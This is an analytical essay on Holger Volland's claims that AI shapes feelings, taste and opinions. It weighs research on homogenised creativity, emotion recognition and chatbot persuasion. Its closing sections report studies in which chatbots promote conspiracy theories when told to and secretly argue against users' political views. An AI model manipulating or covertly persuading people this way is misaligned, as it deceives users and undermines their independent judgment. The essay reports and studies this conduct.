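# Holger Volland on how AI shapes what people feel, like and think

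## Who Volland is and what he claims

Holger Volland is a German media manager and author who writes about the effect of artificial intelligence on culture. His *Die kreative Macht der Maschinen* (*The Creative Power of Machines*, 2018) is a popular book on programs that paint, compose, write and talk. In its subtitle, Volland claims that artificial intelligences determine what people will feel and think tomorrow.

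Volland studied information science and worked in Berlin and New York for Pixelpark, one of the first multimedia agencies. According to his publisher Beltz, he then set up a consultancy, led the New Economy Business School, taught design in Wismar and curated exhibitions of contemporary art in Argentina and Germany. He became vice-president of the Frankfurt Book Fair and founded its festival for digital culture, THE ARTS+. In January 2022, brand eins (2022), the Hamburg publisher of a monthly business magazine, announced his appointment to its board. He is now the company's chief executive. Freelance Unlocked's *Holger Volland* lists his June 2026 talk on the automation of expertise.

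Two more books followed the first. *The future is smart. You too?*, published by Mosaik, answers a hundred questions about digital everyday life, according to Eyes & Ears of Europe's *Holger Volland* (2023). Frankfurter Buchmesse's speaker profile, *Holger Volland*, dates the book to 2021. Volland's *OVERLOAD* (2024), a 128-page book that Rowohlt released on 14 May, covers the flood of machine-made media and the difficulty of telling real from fake.

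### A new Rembrandt

Volland came to the subject as an enthusiast. His father, an IT specialist, gave him a Commodore 64 when he was a child, and from the age of twenty he earned his living by persuading people to take up new technology. His grandmother, by contrast, refused to draw money from a cash machine because nobody would be there to help her if it cheated her. Volland opens the book with her, and at the end of the introduction he grants that she would be a little bit right if people left decisions entirely to machines.

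Volland lost his own confidence on a Tuesday evening in autumn 2016, the day before the Book Fair opened. A courier delivered a large flat parcel that he was supposed to keep for an event the next day, but he was curious and unwrapped it. Inside was a portrait of a young bearded man in a broad-brimmed hat and a pleated white collar that looked like a Rembrandt. When he ran his fingers over the paint, it felt like plastic.

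The picture came from a project called The Next Rembrandt. Software analysed many of the painter's portraits to identify how he shaped eyes, ears and mouths, where he put light and shadow, and how he used clothing. More than 340 years after Rembrandt's death, it generated a new portrait of a man who had never lived. 3D printers imitated the brushwork with layers of UV ink. Volland was sure that he would not have spotted the picture as computer-generated in a museum, though he admits that he is no expert on baroque art. Gary Schwartz, who is an expert, told the developers that they had identified the features "that make a Rembrandt a Rembrandt". His praise does not settle Volland's question of whether the picture could deceive a specialist.

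Volland was most troubled that software had determined the facial expression of an invented person. For the first time, he wondered whether his trust in smart technology had been justified. He spent almost a year reading studies and talking to engineers, scientists, artists and musicians, and felt euphoria and dread by turns.

### From data to feelings

Volland uses the term Kreative Künstliche Intelligenz (KKI), or creative artificial intelligence, for AI applications that produce original work such as music, images or designs, including the Rembrandt software behind the portrait. He concedes that this software has no style of its own and only imitates the old master, but he calls it creative because it invents pictures that did not exist before. He points out that great painters also began by copying their role models.

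The term does not imply a human-like mind. When the book appeared, all AI was what specialists call weak AI, in which each program masters a single field, often better than people do. Strong AI, which would manage every mental task a human can, existed only in theory. The two were easier to tell apart then than they are now. In *Künstliche Intelligenz in Kunst und Kultur*, a volume by Francke, Ewerth and colleagues from a conference held in May 2019, the computer scientist Ralph Ewerth could still assume that a translation program is useless for rewording a text within one language. A chatbot such as ChatGPT can both translate a text and reword it.

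Volland begins his argument by saying that language, pictures, films, music, architecture and even sex are turning into digital records, and that Google and other companies are scanning cultural works systematically. He expected a complete database of the world's art before long. He writes that technology companies are motivated by money, and describes a gold rush in which they want to turn the whole of people's lives and experience into products.

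The records are valuable because of machine learning, in which software finds rules in many examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Volland explains it with spam filters. An old-style filter threw out every e-mail that contained the word "Viagra". A doctor lost a newsletter with a scientific article about the drug, while a spammer who wrote "blue pill" got through to millions. A learning filter tracks what recipients do with their mail. If many of them quickly discard messages with "blue pill", the filter treats the phrase as a warning sign. It lets through a message that is full of medical terms and doesn't contain "Buy!".

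He likens this to the way people learn and describes artificial neural networks, in simplified terms, as replicas of the brain. Ewerth's account is more technical and more useful. An artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. Its output is y = f(Σθᵢxᵢ − θ₀), where the xᵢ are the inputs, the θᵢ the weights, θ₀ the threshold and f the function that determines whether the neuron "fires". Training changes the weights after each wrong answer, so that the same mistake becomes less likely. Volland writes that the software draws up its rules with complete autonomy. He is right about the rules, but people still choose the task and the examples, and in supervised learning they also have to tell the system what each example shows.

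Next, the programs begin to create and to talk. Volland reasons that the methods that work on the human genome also work on the colours of paintings or the contents of libraries, and that a program that has found the patterns in a body of work can generate more of it. In his own essay for the 2019 volume, he cites an experiment by the researcher Ahmed Elgammal. A jury looked at images from a program trained on abstract expressionist paintings and at abstract works from the 2016 Art Basel fair. The jurors attributed 53 per cent of the program's images and 41 per cent of the works from the fair to a human being, and they rated the program's images higher for novelty, complexity and appeal. This is decent evidence that viewers cannot tell the two apart in abstract art, which has no faces or hands for a program to get wrong. As Volland reports it, the experiment did not test whether the images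 changed how anybody felt.

As the programs learn, they become black boxes, because nobody has written down the rules they follow. People can see the task that goes in and the solution that comes out, but not the steps in between. Volland writes that even experts often do not know why a system solved a task in a particular way.

Volland remarks that hardly any of his readers have a humanoid robot working in the kitchen, but that AI already runs in the background of daily life. He also claims that algorithms govern large parts of the world without our noticing. This argument is looser than it looks, because he defines algorithms so broadly. His examples include the Dijkstra algorithm, which a satnav uses to find the fastest route, and PageRank, which sorts search results. People wrote both, and neither is a black box in his sense. He also counts cooking recipes and traffic rules as simple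 algorithms. Under that definition his claim is unsurprising, and it becomes interesting only when it concerns programs that learn.

Volland concludes from all this that AI has crept into large parts of our lives and "thereby" influences how we think, act and feel. But a program can be clever, opaque and widespread without changing people's feelings much. Showing an effect would require comparing people who used the program with similar people who did not, and Volland offers no such comparison in the introduction.

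Volland also argues that Western culture rests on the belief that humans are unique because they create. Judaism and Christianity see this ability as a likeness to God, and most philosophers regard humans as makers of their own world. If programs can now make art, people may have to give up that special place, as their ancestors gave up the idea that the Earth stands at the centre of the universe. Volland thinks everything points to such a second Copernican turn. But this turn concerns how humans see themselves. They could lose their monopoly on painting portraits and still feel and think as before, and a recommendation list that never created anything could still influence them.

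### Influence or determine?

Volland does not separate three claims that are easier to judge individually. He says that machines influence what people think, do and feel, that people don't notice this influence, and, in the subtitle, that machines determine the outcome. Each claim can hold without the others. For example, shoppers may buy a product even though they know an advertiser is trying to influence them, and a spam filter works unnoticed but changes few convictions.

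The claim about influence dominates the introduction. Volland uses the German verb *beeinflussen*, to influence, when he announces what he will show and again when he explains why readers should understand how the programs work. He makes the claim about stealth when he describes AI in the background of daily life. The word for "determine", *bestimmen*, is most prominent on the cover. The Book Fair translated it literally for an English extract, Volland's *Why Artificial Intelligence determines what we feel and think* (2018). Beltz used a stronger verb when it offered the foreign rights under the title *Why artificial intelligence dictates what we will think and feel tomorrow* (2018).

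In the introduction, Volland writes that algorithms "determine" large parts of our world, but he never says there that they determine feelings. He asks whether machines are taking the shaping of his life out of his hands, then immediately wonders whether this fear comes from films such as *Matrix* and *Terminator*. He ends by hoping that people will decide for themselves when not to use the solutions of creative AI. His German word for this is *selbstbestimmt* (self-determined), which contains the same verb, "determine", but here people do the determining. At the start of the chapter on language, he writes more bluntly that nobody can stop the technology, but that people can and must shape its influence on them.

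That appeal would be pointless if machines really determined what people feel. The subtitle makes more sense as a warning about the future, and the introduction as a description of the present. Together they give a conditional thesis that machines already influence people, and that this influence will become control unless people learn how the programs work and insist on a say. This thesis is weaker than the cover's claim, but it is fairer to judge Volland by it because it is the one he defends.

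### Machines as living beings

In his 2018 writing, Volland speaks of "artificial intelligences" in the plural, "quite unscientifically" as he admits, because, he says, programs have become so independent that they behave like living beings. He writes that they have earned the right to be treated as persons. He heads the chapter on language with the statement that machines read Shakespeare so that they can steer our lives.

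The science journalist Manuela Lenzen objects to this way of talking, without naming Volland, in the essay printed directly before his in the volume by Francke and colleagues. She argues that people tend to suspect a mind in anything that moves at a human pace, rolls its eyes or speaks. They also assume that abilities which go together in humans must go together in machines, so they find it hard to imagine a program that plays chess like a grandmaster but cannot tell apples from pears. Stories from the golem to science fiction add the idea that machines are ruthless and hungry for power. As a result, people mostly overrate machines and fear things that machines are far from being able to do. Lenzen still thinks technology can do harm without being superhumanly clever, but writes that we should be afraid "in the right place".

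The objection applies quite strongly to Volland's text. His chapter heading gives the machines a motive of their own for reading Shakespeare, but a few pages later he gives the real reason, which is that companies want software to replace call-centre staff, learn more about customers and produce texts more cheaply. The Rembrandt story has the same problem, since it says an AI "thought up" the young man and mentions the developers only when Schwartz compliments them. A reader who learns to fear the software may overlook the people who ordered it, to whom Volland's grandmother could have complained.

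Still, some of Lenzen's evidence supports Volland. She reports that Paul Robinette's team at the Georgia Institute of Technology simulated a fire and found people willing to follow a robot into a windowless room. In studies by Kerstin Dautenhahn's group, participants poured orange juice over a pot plant because a robot asked them to, or used their absent host's password to log into his computer. Lenzen calls this overtrust, meaning that people grant a complicated machine an authority it has not earned. It is also a form of influence, though only on actions and in staged situations. Volland had felt a milder form of it himself. In a 2019 retelling of the Rembrandt evening, he says he suddenly noticed that he was treating the picture as if a human painter had considered every detail. If people react to machines this way, personification may be part of how the influence works, as well as a careless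 way to describe it.

By the time of that essay, Volland had become more careful than in the book, where he had pictured algorithms as students in a kind of virtual academy. He now distinguished the creative process from its result. He wrote that algorithms have no identity, experience or senses against which to check a work while they make it, and that they deliver the result at once, without the reflecting and discarding that human creativity needs. He still used the term "creative AI" and now also worried about uniform taste, but he thought AI could have truly individual and intended ideas only if it was strong AI, which did not exist.

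His later statements are more sober. In Frankfurter Buchmesse's interview *The most exciting developments for the industry are taking place* (2024), he says that works created autonomously by AI play almost no economic role in publishing. He says the important uses are faster translation, summarising and text editing, all in the background.

On a podcast by the company marbet, recorded after ChatGPT arrived, Volland says he deliberately uses the term "data-processing systems". He thinks humans are still more creative than AI. Machines, he says, imitate human creativity but lack the drive to be original and the pleasure people take in destruction. This claim is about motives, so better machine-made pictures would not refute it. It also doesn't make machines less influential, since a system without drives can still move the person who listens to it. Volland compares ChatGPT to the light bulb,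 which made night work and evening city life possible although electricity already existed. According to marbet's summary of his position, AI will have a considerable influence on everyone's life, and the form it takes is largely up to us.

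## Does AI make taste more uniform?

In his essay for the 2019 volume by Francke and colleagues, Volland defines creativity as a trained ability to make something original and ideally useful. People need time to reflect and discard ideas, and each finished work adds to the experience they bring to the next. Volland thinks that the better a work fits its maker's identity, the more it convinces other people.

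Volland finds it practical that a program can deliver a translation, a retouched picture or a newspaper article, but he thinks that when many people use the same creative helpers, "extremely high and uniform" standards of taste take hold. His example is the Instagram portrait, which he describes as a quasi-standard. Phone makers have built its look into their camera apps, with functions that detect smiles, intensify colours and make faces look younger. People then have to compete with what machines produce, and he expects them to often feel inadequate by comparison.

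Volland also expects AI to produce a flood of new works. Serial production only copies existing works, but a system that has learned to compose a Bach chorale can write endless variations. Volland calls this serial creation. He predicted that companies would choose such music for shops and advertisements because it costs less, that software would design more social media posts, and that people would no longer play a decisive part in designing online banners.

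Serial creation and uniform taste can occur together, since a thousand new chorales may all sound like Bach. In his phrase about standards, Volland claims both that works get better and that they become more alike.

### Elgammal's pictures

In the experiment by Ahmed Elgammal's group that Volland cites, viewers attributed the program's images to a human artist in 53 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent for works from Art Basel. Elgammal, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *CAN*, recruited 18 people on Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs and collected ten responses to each image. Volland leaves out that they also showed 25 paintings by Abstract Expressionist masters, which viewers attributed to a human artist in 85 per cent of cases. The figure for the two sets of human paintings together was 62 per cent, higher than the program's 53.

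Art Basel scored low partly because the researchers excluded works with clear figures or obvious brush strokes, which might have revealed a human painter, before picking 25 at random. The order of the questions also affected the answers. In another round, viewers rated each image for novelty, complexity and other qualities before guessing its origin, and the program's score rose from 53 to 75 per cent. Art Basel reached 48 per cent and the masters stayed at 85.

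Elgammal and colleagues trained the program on 75,753 paintings in 25 styles from the fifteenth century onwards. Fewer than 4 per cent were Abstract Expressionist, although Volland writes that the program learned from Abstract Expressionist paintings. One part of the system, the generator, makes images. Another, the discriminator, signals to the generator whether each image looks like art and how easily it fits a known style. The generator scores best when its images pass as art but fit no known style. Art history students compared these images with those from a version without the style signal. They picked the full system's images as more novel in 59 per cent of cases and as more appealing in 60 per cent.

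This detail counts against Volland's argument because it means developers can reward a program for departing from the norm. Another counterexample in his essay is the Berlin painter Roman Lipski, who works with an algorithm that takes apart and recombines his own pictures. There is no obvious reason why a tool trained on one painter's work would make his pictures more like other people's.

In the experiment, a small group liked the program's pictures about as much as the masters' (3.2 against 3.3 on a five-point scale) and more than the works from the fair (2.8). This doesn't show that their tastes became more alike. To show that, researchers would have to measure how much people's preferences differ from one another before and after they have lived with such pictures for a while.

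### From chorales to songs

In the essay printed after Volland's, the AI researcher Kai-Uwe Kühnberger asks whether software can be creative in music. He describes a program that blends two old cadences, the chord sequences that close a phrase, into a chord substitution that jazz musicians developed centuries later. He writes that this looks creative to a naive observer. He is less impressed by neural networks, whose results he calls mixed, but he finds DeepBach, the chorale program that Volland admires, fairly convincing.

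Kühnberger concluded that creativity would very probably remain exclusive to humans "for some time yet", because machines could not yet make works clearly at a human level. He did not expect AI to make professional musicians obsolete in the next few years, but he did expect it to supply functional music, for example in computer games. He and Volland therefore agree about music for shops and advertisements. They differ more in how they judge creativity. Volland looks for the maker's identity in the work, whereas Kühnberger defines a system as creative if unbiased observers would call its behaviour creative.

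By Kühnberger's standard, humans did not keep their special place in music for long. Programs such as Suno and Udio now generate whole songs. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), a release by the French streaming service Deezer, reports a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries that Ipsos carried out for the company in 2025. In a blind test with two AI songs and one real one, 97 per cent of people could not tell the difference.

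A success rate of 3 per cent is well below what guessing would produce. Somebody who tossed a coin for each of the three songs would get all of them right 12.5 per cent of the time, and somebody who only had to guess which song was real would succeed one time in three. Either the AI songs sounded more human than the real one, or the scoring was strict, for instance because "don't know" counted as a failure. In either case, few listeners can rely on their ears to tell the songs apart. But a song can pass for human without containing an original musical idea, so the test does not refute Volland's view that machines lack individual ideas.

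### Better works, less variety

Homogenisation is a fall in the variety of works or tastes across a population, and it can happen even while every work gets better. Suppose ten people each write a story with a different plot, and readers give every story 5 points out of 10. Now six of them ask the same chatbot for an idea, and all six get a hunt for lost treasure. Their stories improve to 7 points, so the average rises to 6.2 and nobody's story gets worse. But ten stories form 45 pairs, and 15 of those pairs now have the same plot, so the share of pairs with different plots has fallen from 100 to 67 per cent.

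*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports this pattern in an experiment with 293 writers and 600 evaluators. The writers wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone, a second could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Evaluators rated the stories from the one-idea group 5.4 per cent higher for novelty than unaided stories, and those from the five-idea group 8.1 per cent higher. For usefulness, meaning roughly whether the story could become a published book, the gains were 3.7 and 9.0 per cent.

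The less creative writers gained most and caught up with the more creative ones. This fits Volland's remark about high standards. There is less support for his prediction about inadequacy, because writers with access to AI ideas judged their own stories no differently from writers without access. However, nobody asked them to compare themselves with a machine.

The stories also became more alike. The researchers converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how close each story was to the average of the others in its group. On a scale of 0 to 100, similarity rose by 0.87 points with one idea and by 0.72 points with up to five. The scores of the unaided stories spanned only 8.1 points, so these increases amount to 10.7 and 8.9 per cent of that range. I would call this a modest effect from one short suggestion.

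Later work looked at what happens as more people use the same AI. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, describe the variety of a pool of works with a formula:

D(x) = (1 − x)² · D₁ + x² · D₂ + 2x(1 − x) · D₃

Here x is the share of people who use the AI. D₁ is the average difference between two works made without it, D₂ the difference between two works made with it, and D₃ the difference between one of each. In a large population of treasure-hunt writers, D₁ and D₃ are 1 and D₂ is 0, so the formula becomes 1 − x². If a fifth of the writers use the chatbot, variety is still 0.96. At three fifths it is 0.64, and when everybody uses it, it is zero. Average quality rises in a straight line as more writers use the chatbot. The early users therefore benefit while barely reducing variety, and most of the loss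 comes as later users join them.

Nguyen and colleagues collected 50 works for every combination of eight tasks and eleven arrangements, which ranged from people working alone to people copying the AI. One task asked why the stars might be disappearing one by one. People suggested that an artist was erasing an illusion, that a cloud was passing, or that aliens were draining the stars' energy. Three answers from the AI all involved dark matter drifting across the galaxy. Copying the AI raised quality the most but also reduced variety the most. The researchers simulated the spread of AI by mixing these works in different proportions, so they did not observe people deciding whether to use it.

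AI did not always reduce variety. When a single model supplied ideas and people wrote the text, the scientific hypotheses were more varied than those of people working alone, and the stories were only slightly less varied. In most arrangements, more variety also remained when the AI drew on five models and a range of personas.

In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked 644 people to complete sentences such as "It feels like ..." with a metaphor for a boring class or a messy room, and to explain it. When GPT-4o suggested the metaphors, they became clearly more uniform (similarity rose by 0.036 on a scale whose maximum is 1). When people invented the metaphors and the AI suggested only the explanations, the change in similarity was 0.007, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But when the researchers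 included the explanations in the comparison, this group's texts were also more alike than those of people working alone.

The two studies' results seem to conflict on whether AI ideas are harmful. They are consistent if variety survives mainly in the parts people write themselves. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, people had to turn the AI's ideas into their own text, whereas writers in the metaphor experiment could use a suggestion unchanged. This is only a plausible explanation, because the tasks also differed in other ways.

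Dong and Yakura also found that language models can produce many metaphors without matching the variety of human ones, which bears on serial creation. They had three models imitate the backgrounds of all their writers, and every simulated pool was less varied than every human one. The best model reached 75 per cent of the variety of people working without AI. Increasing the randomness helped only up to a point. One model got further, but about one in seven of its words was gibberish.

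Financial incentives can make writing produced with AI somewhat less uniform. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) ran two randomised trials in which people could talk freely with a chatbot. In one, 200 participants wrote short stories, and in the other, 400 wrote a pitch for a digital camera. Half of each group could earn a bonus for originality and the rest for technical quality. Among those using AI, the originality bonus led to more varied texts, though the effect was statistically significant only for the pitches. Participants offered this bonus kept using the chatbot but copied less of its wording. Their texts were still less varied than those of people writing alone, and participants with more AI experience produced more uniform texts.

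These results make Volland's example of background music look more worrying. A shop that wants cheap, inoffensive music has little reason to pay for originality, so it lacks the incentive that restored some variety in the trials. Volland is later optimistic on the podcast by marbet, where he says that people and machines working together combine the best of both worlds and that the result certainly deserves to be called creative. The experiments support that optimism for individual works, but mostly not for the variety across many works.

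All these studies measure what people make, not what they like. Doshi and Hauser came closer to measuring taste when they asked evaluators whether a story had changed what they expected of future stories. Stories by writers given up to five AI ideas did so slightly more than stories written without AI. If AI-assisted stories change readers' expectations and also resemble each other, tastes could converge. But the evaluators answered right after reading, and nobody checked what they chose to read later.

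### What people get to hear

Recommender systems, which choose or rank what each user sees or hears, act on taste more directly than writing tools do. They can make people's tastes more alike by sending everyone to the same hits. They can also lead each listener into a separate niche, which narrows that person's listening but makes the population's more varied.

Volland's worry about uniform standards applies to hits but not to niche music. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would have to give some listeners personal recommendations and others the same list of hits, then compare the variety in each person's listening and in each group's listening as a whole.

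The supply of AI music has grown much faster than its audience. According to Europa Press' *La música generada con IA supera ya el 50%* (2026), AI-generated tracks had passed half of new daily uploads to Deezer by July. In October the company counted nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of deliveries on peak days. This is serial creation on the scale that Volland predicted. Yet Wendel puts such tracks at only 1 to 3 per cent of streams, and says that up to 85 per cent of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, meaning that somebody manipulated the count to collect royalties. If that upper figure still held, genuine listening to AI tracks would be less than half a per cent of all streams.

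The figure is low partly because Deezer removes fully AI-generated tracks from its recommendations. A service that recommended them might have a quite different figure. Deezer also sells the software that detects these tracks, so it has an interest in presenting them as a problem.

Many people have AI-generated music in their libraries without knowing it. In a second Ipsos survey, published in November (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*), 74 per cent of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Deezer checked the libraries of more than 53,000 people who joined from other services in October and found at least one such track in nearly 57 per cent of them. The figures come from different groups, and a single track was enough for a library to count, but the gap is wide. It is stronger evidence for Volland's claim that AI works in the background of daily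 life than for his claim about taste. In the same survey, 54 per cent of respondents expected AI to bring more low-quality, generic-sounding music to streaming platforms, although this doesn't measure what they hear.

The counts also miss songs that musicians made with some help from AI. Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, told Reuters that these are harder to detect, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter as Survey Finds User Demand* (2026). These songs are comparable to the stories and metaphors that people wrote with a chatbot, which the experiments found were more like one another.

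## Can machines steer feelings and opinions?

Volland bases his argument about feelings and opinions mainly on language. As a schoolboy, he underlined a sentence in Hermann Hesse's *Siddhartha* in which a lonely man feels his heart freeze like a small animal. He realised that language can convey feelings far beyond the meaning of the words. In the language chapter of his 2018 book, he asks what will happen when machines can use language this way too.

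Volland thinks machines that study our books and documents get to know us better than any human anthropologist could. He expects voice assistants to book trips, sell insurance and give health advice, and to do so better the less they feel like computers. In the film *Her*, a man falls in love with an AI he knows only as a voice, which Volland puts down partly to how perfectly the voice is modulated. He calls language a weapon that people have always used for economic or political advantage, and wonders what will happen when competing companies or states can have machines wield it.

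Volland admits that nobody knows how daily contact with machines that talk and write will affect the psyche, especially if those machines have access to everything about us. That was fair in 2018, and researchers have since tested parts of the question.

In *OVERLOAD*, Volland turns to how fakes damage trust. The book began with a claim he kept finding, that AI could generate about 90 per cent of online content by 2026. *Nature* and the *New York Times* had printed it, and many outlets credited the European police agency Europol. Volland traced the citations to a 2020 book by Nina Schick, in which the founder of Synthesia, a company that makes synthetic video, guesses that such video may account for up to 90 per cent of all video within three to five years. His guess about video had become an expert estimate for all online content. Rowohlt nevertheless advertises Volland's book with an estimate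 of "well over 90%".

Volland suspects the figure may be too low, though he expects the share to differ widely between media. His main argument doesn't depend on the figure. He thinks a single report that turns out to be unreliable shakes people's trust in all the others, and that politicians exploit this by dismissing real evidence as fake. He expects fakes to become routine and to harm democracy, which relies on the media. He supports this with examples from Russia and from Donald Trump's campaigning, but not with measurements.

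This worry is in tension with the one in the earlier book, because a public that believes nothing, though badly off, is also harder to persuade of anything.

### Reading feelings

Software that adapts to people's moods first has to detect them. Volland's publisher, Beltz, advertises his 2018 book with the claim that algorithms influence our senses and know what we want, but its description doesn't explain how a program would determine this.

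Emotion recognition software works from faces, voices, text or body signals. People first label many recordings, for example as angry, happy or neutral. The software turns each recording into numbers, such as the position of the eyebrows or the pitch of the voice, and learns which numbers go with which label. For a new recording, it calculates a probability for each label and usually reports the most likely one. MCML's *Björn Schuller Featured in t3n on AI and Emotion Recognition* (2026), a notice from a Munich research centre, describes this reliance on human labels and points to its limits.

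The main weakness is that the labels record what other people saw. If three raters call a woman in a video angry, the software learns to predict that label, and may do so very accurately even if she was only concentrating.

This matters more because faces don't show feelings reliably. Peters (2021) recounts in *Emotionserkennung mittels künstlicher Intelligenz* that until the 1960s most psychologists thought culture shaped facial expressions. Paul Ekman and others then reported that people in different cultures express emotions in similar ways, and their studies started the search for universal expressions. Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues disputed the idea in a large review, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019). They found that people scowl, on average, less than a third of the time when they are angry, and that they also scowl for other reasons.

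Suppose a company films 1,000 customers, of whom 100 are angry. If 30 per cent of the angry customers scowl and 5 per cent of the others do, 30 angry customers and 45 others will scowl. Software that detected every scowl and labelled it as anger would be wrong in 60 per cent of its alarms and would miss 70 of the 100 angry people. Better cameras would not solve the problem, because the software in this example already detects every scowl. All the numbers except the 30 per cent are invented.

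How much such errors matter depends on the use. A brief by the Austrian Parliament describes car systems, already on sale, that monitor steering or head position for signs of fatigue. It also describes iBorderCtrl, an EU project to develop a lie detector that would analyse travellers' tiny facial movements at the border. A false alarm could do far more harm to an honest traveller than to a driver.

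People often tell chatbots how they feel, for example by typing "I'm furious", which is easier for software to interpret than a facial expression. In *Gefühle der Zukunft*, the philosopher Weber-Guskar dates the merger of language models with emotion technology to May 2024, when OpenAI launched GPT-4o. This development fits Volland's emphasis on language.

Researchers have also begun to combine emotion sensing with persuasion. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes an experiment in which 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets argued with a chatbot about topics such as education and the cost of living. Before the third of four conversations, the experimenter told them for the first time that the chatbot would now read their heart rate and pupil size. The group is too small for firm conclusions, but the set-up comes close to a machine that has more information about people than they have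 given it.

### Changing feelings

Software can change people's feelings by choosing what they see, even without recognising those feelings. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. They re-ranked the X feeds of 1,256 consenting users for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party, and the researchers showed some users more of these posts and others fewer.

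Users who saw fewer of the hostile posts felt warmer towards the other party, and users who saw more felt colder. The shift was a little over 2 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Seeing more of the posts also made people angrier and sadder straight away. Volland's introduction lacks a comparison of this kind, but the result supports his claim that machines influence feelings. A two-point shift in ten days is too small to call control, though nobody knows whether the effect would grow over years.

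In an older experiment, Facebook changed some users' feeds for one week in January 2012 without telling them. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports the results of the study, which covered 689,003 people. When Facebook hid some of their friends' positive posts, people used fewer positive words in their own. The study shows that a company can secretly influence moods, but the drop was only about 0.1 percentage points, and words in a post are a rough guide to what somebody feels.

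Neither experiment involved a machine that talks, but *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week chatbot trial with 981 people. The researchers assigned each participant to a text chatbot, a chatbot with a neutral voice or one with a more engaging voice. Across all versions, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

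This does not settle Volland's question about the psyche, because participants decided how long to talk, and lonely people may have talked more because they were lonely. The result for voices is more informative, since the researchers chose who got a voice chatbot. At first, voice chatbots seemed to leave people less lonely and less dependent than text chatbots did, but this advantage faded with heavy use. That fits badly with *Her*, in which the voice helps to create the attachment. Still, using an assigned chatbot for four weeks is different from a relationship someone has sought out.

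### Changing opinions

The evidence on opinions is stronger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal on a scale of 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

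The AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points more than the control chat did. Ordinary online workers moved them by 4.7 points and professional canvassers by 6.9. Elite debaters, including four world champions, reached 8.3 after choosing the issues themselves and spending about eight paid hours preparing. Of the people who opposed a proposal at the start, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human.

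In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. On average, those who talked to an AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 7 pence more. Volland's expectation that machines would sell things seems sound, at least when only £1 is at stake.

There is less support for his explanation that machines persuade people because they know them better than an anthropologist could. If it were right, messages tailored to the individual should work best, but Argyle and colleagues (2025) found no evidence that they persuade much better than a single generic message. Simon's overview of the research, *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), cites a study of more than 42,000 people in Britain in which personalisation also added little. Models that included more facts in their answers were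 more persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues traced the advantage to the same source. The AI wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared.

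Participants also rated the slower AI 7.5 points more human-like, yet it was less persuasive. Volland's rule about assistants may hold for booking a trip, but the AI won these debates by doing something no human could.

The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up (the correlation was 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). Simon distinguishes persuasion, which offers people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. The distinction is sensible, but someone who reads 37 claims in 15 minutes can't inspect many of them.

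In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told chatbots to argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The chatbots substantially raised belief in the theory when they argued for it and substantially lowered belief when they argued against it. People even trusted AI more after it had promoted the theory. This study is the best support for *OVERLOAD* because it shows people failing to separate true from false while they are being persuaded.

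However, later corrections reversed the damage. The outcome also depended heavily on what people told the chatbots to do, since an instruction to give only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracies. One model, GPT-5.2, refused almost entirely.

Most of the persuasion also wears off. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants from the first three experiments again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Participants in the charity experiment got another pound about four and a half months later, and the earlier conversation no longer had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

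### Open and hidden persuasion

In these experiments the partner openly argued for a position, but the researchers did not tell participants whether it was a person or a machine. Volland asks whether people will still notice when they are talking to a machine, and these participants could be persuaded without knowing whether they were. His introduction describes a broader kind of stealth, in which people don't notice the influence at all.

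Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested the wider kind in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

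The hidden chatbot's arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations over eight weeks, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. If opinions follow a bell curve, somebody in the exact middle would move past about 1 per cent of the population in the first case and 14 per cent in the second. On a question with two answers, the shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

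This supports Volland's view that machines can be powerful persuaders and counts against the idea that their influence is stronger when people don't notice it. It doesn't show that secrecy itself weakens persuasion, because the open conversation was devoted to persuasion, whereas the hidden chatbot had to wait for users to bring up the policy, and most people don't discuss economic policy with a chatbot every day. A fair test of secrecy would use the same arguments at the same length and vary only what people know.

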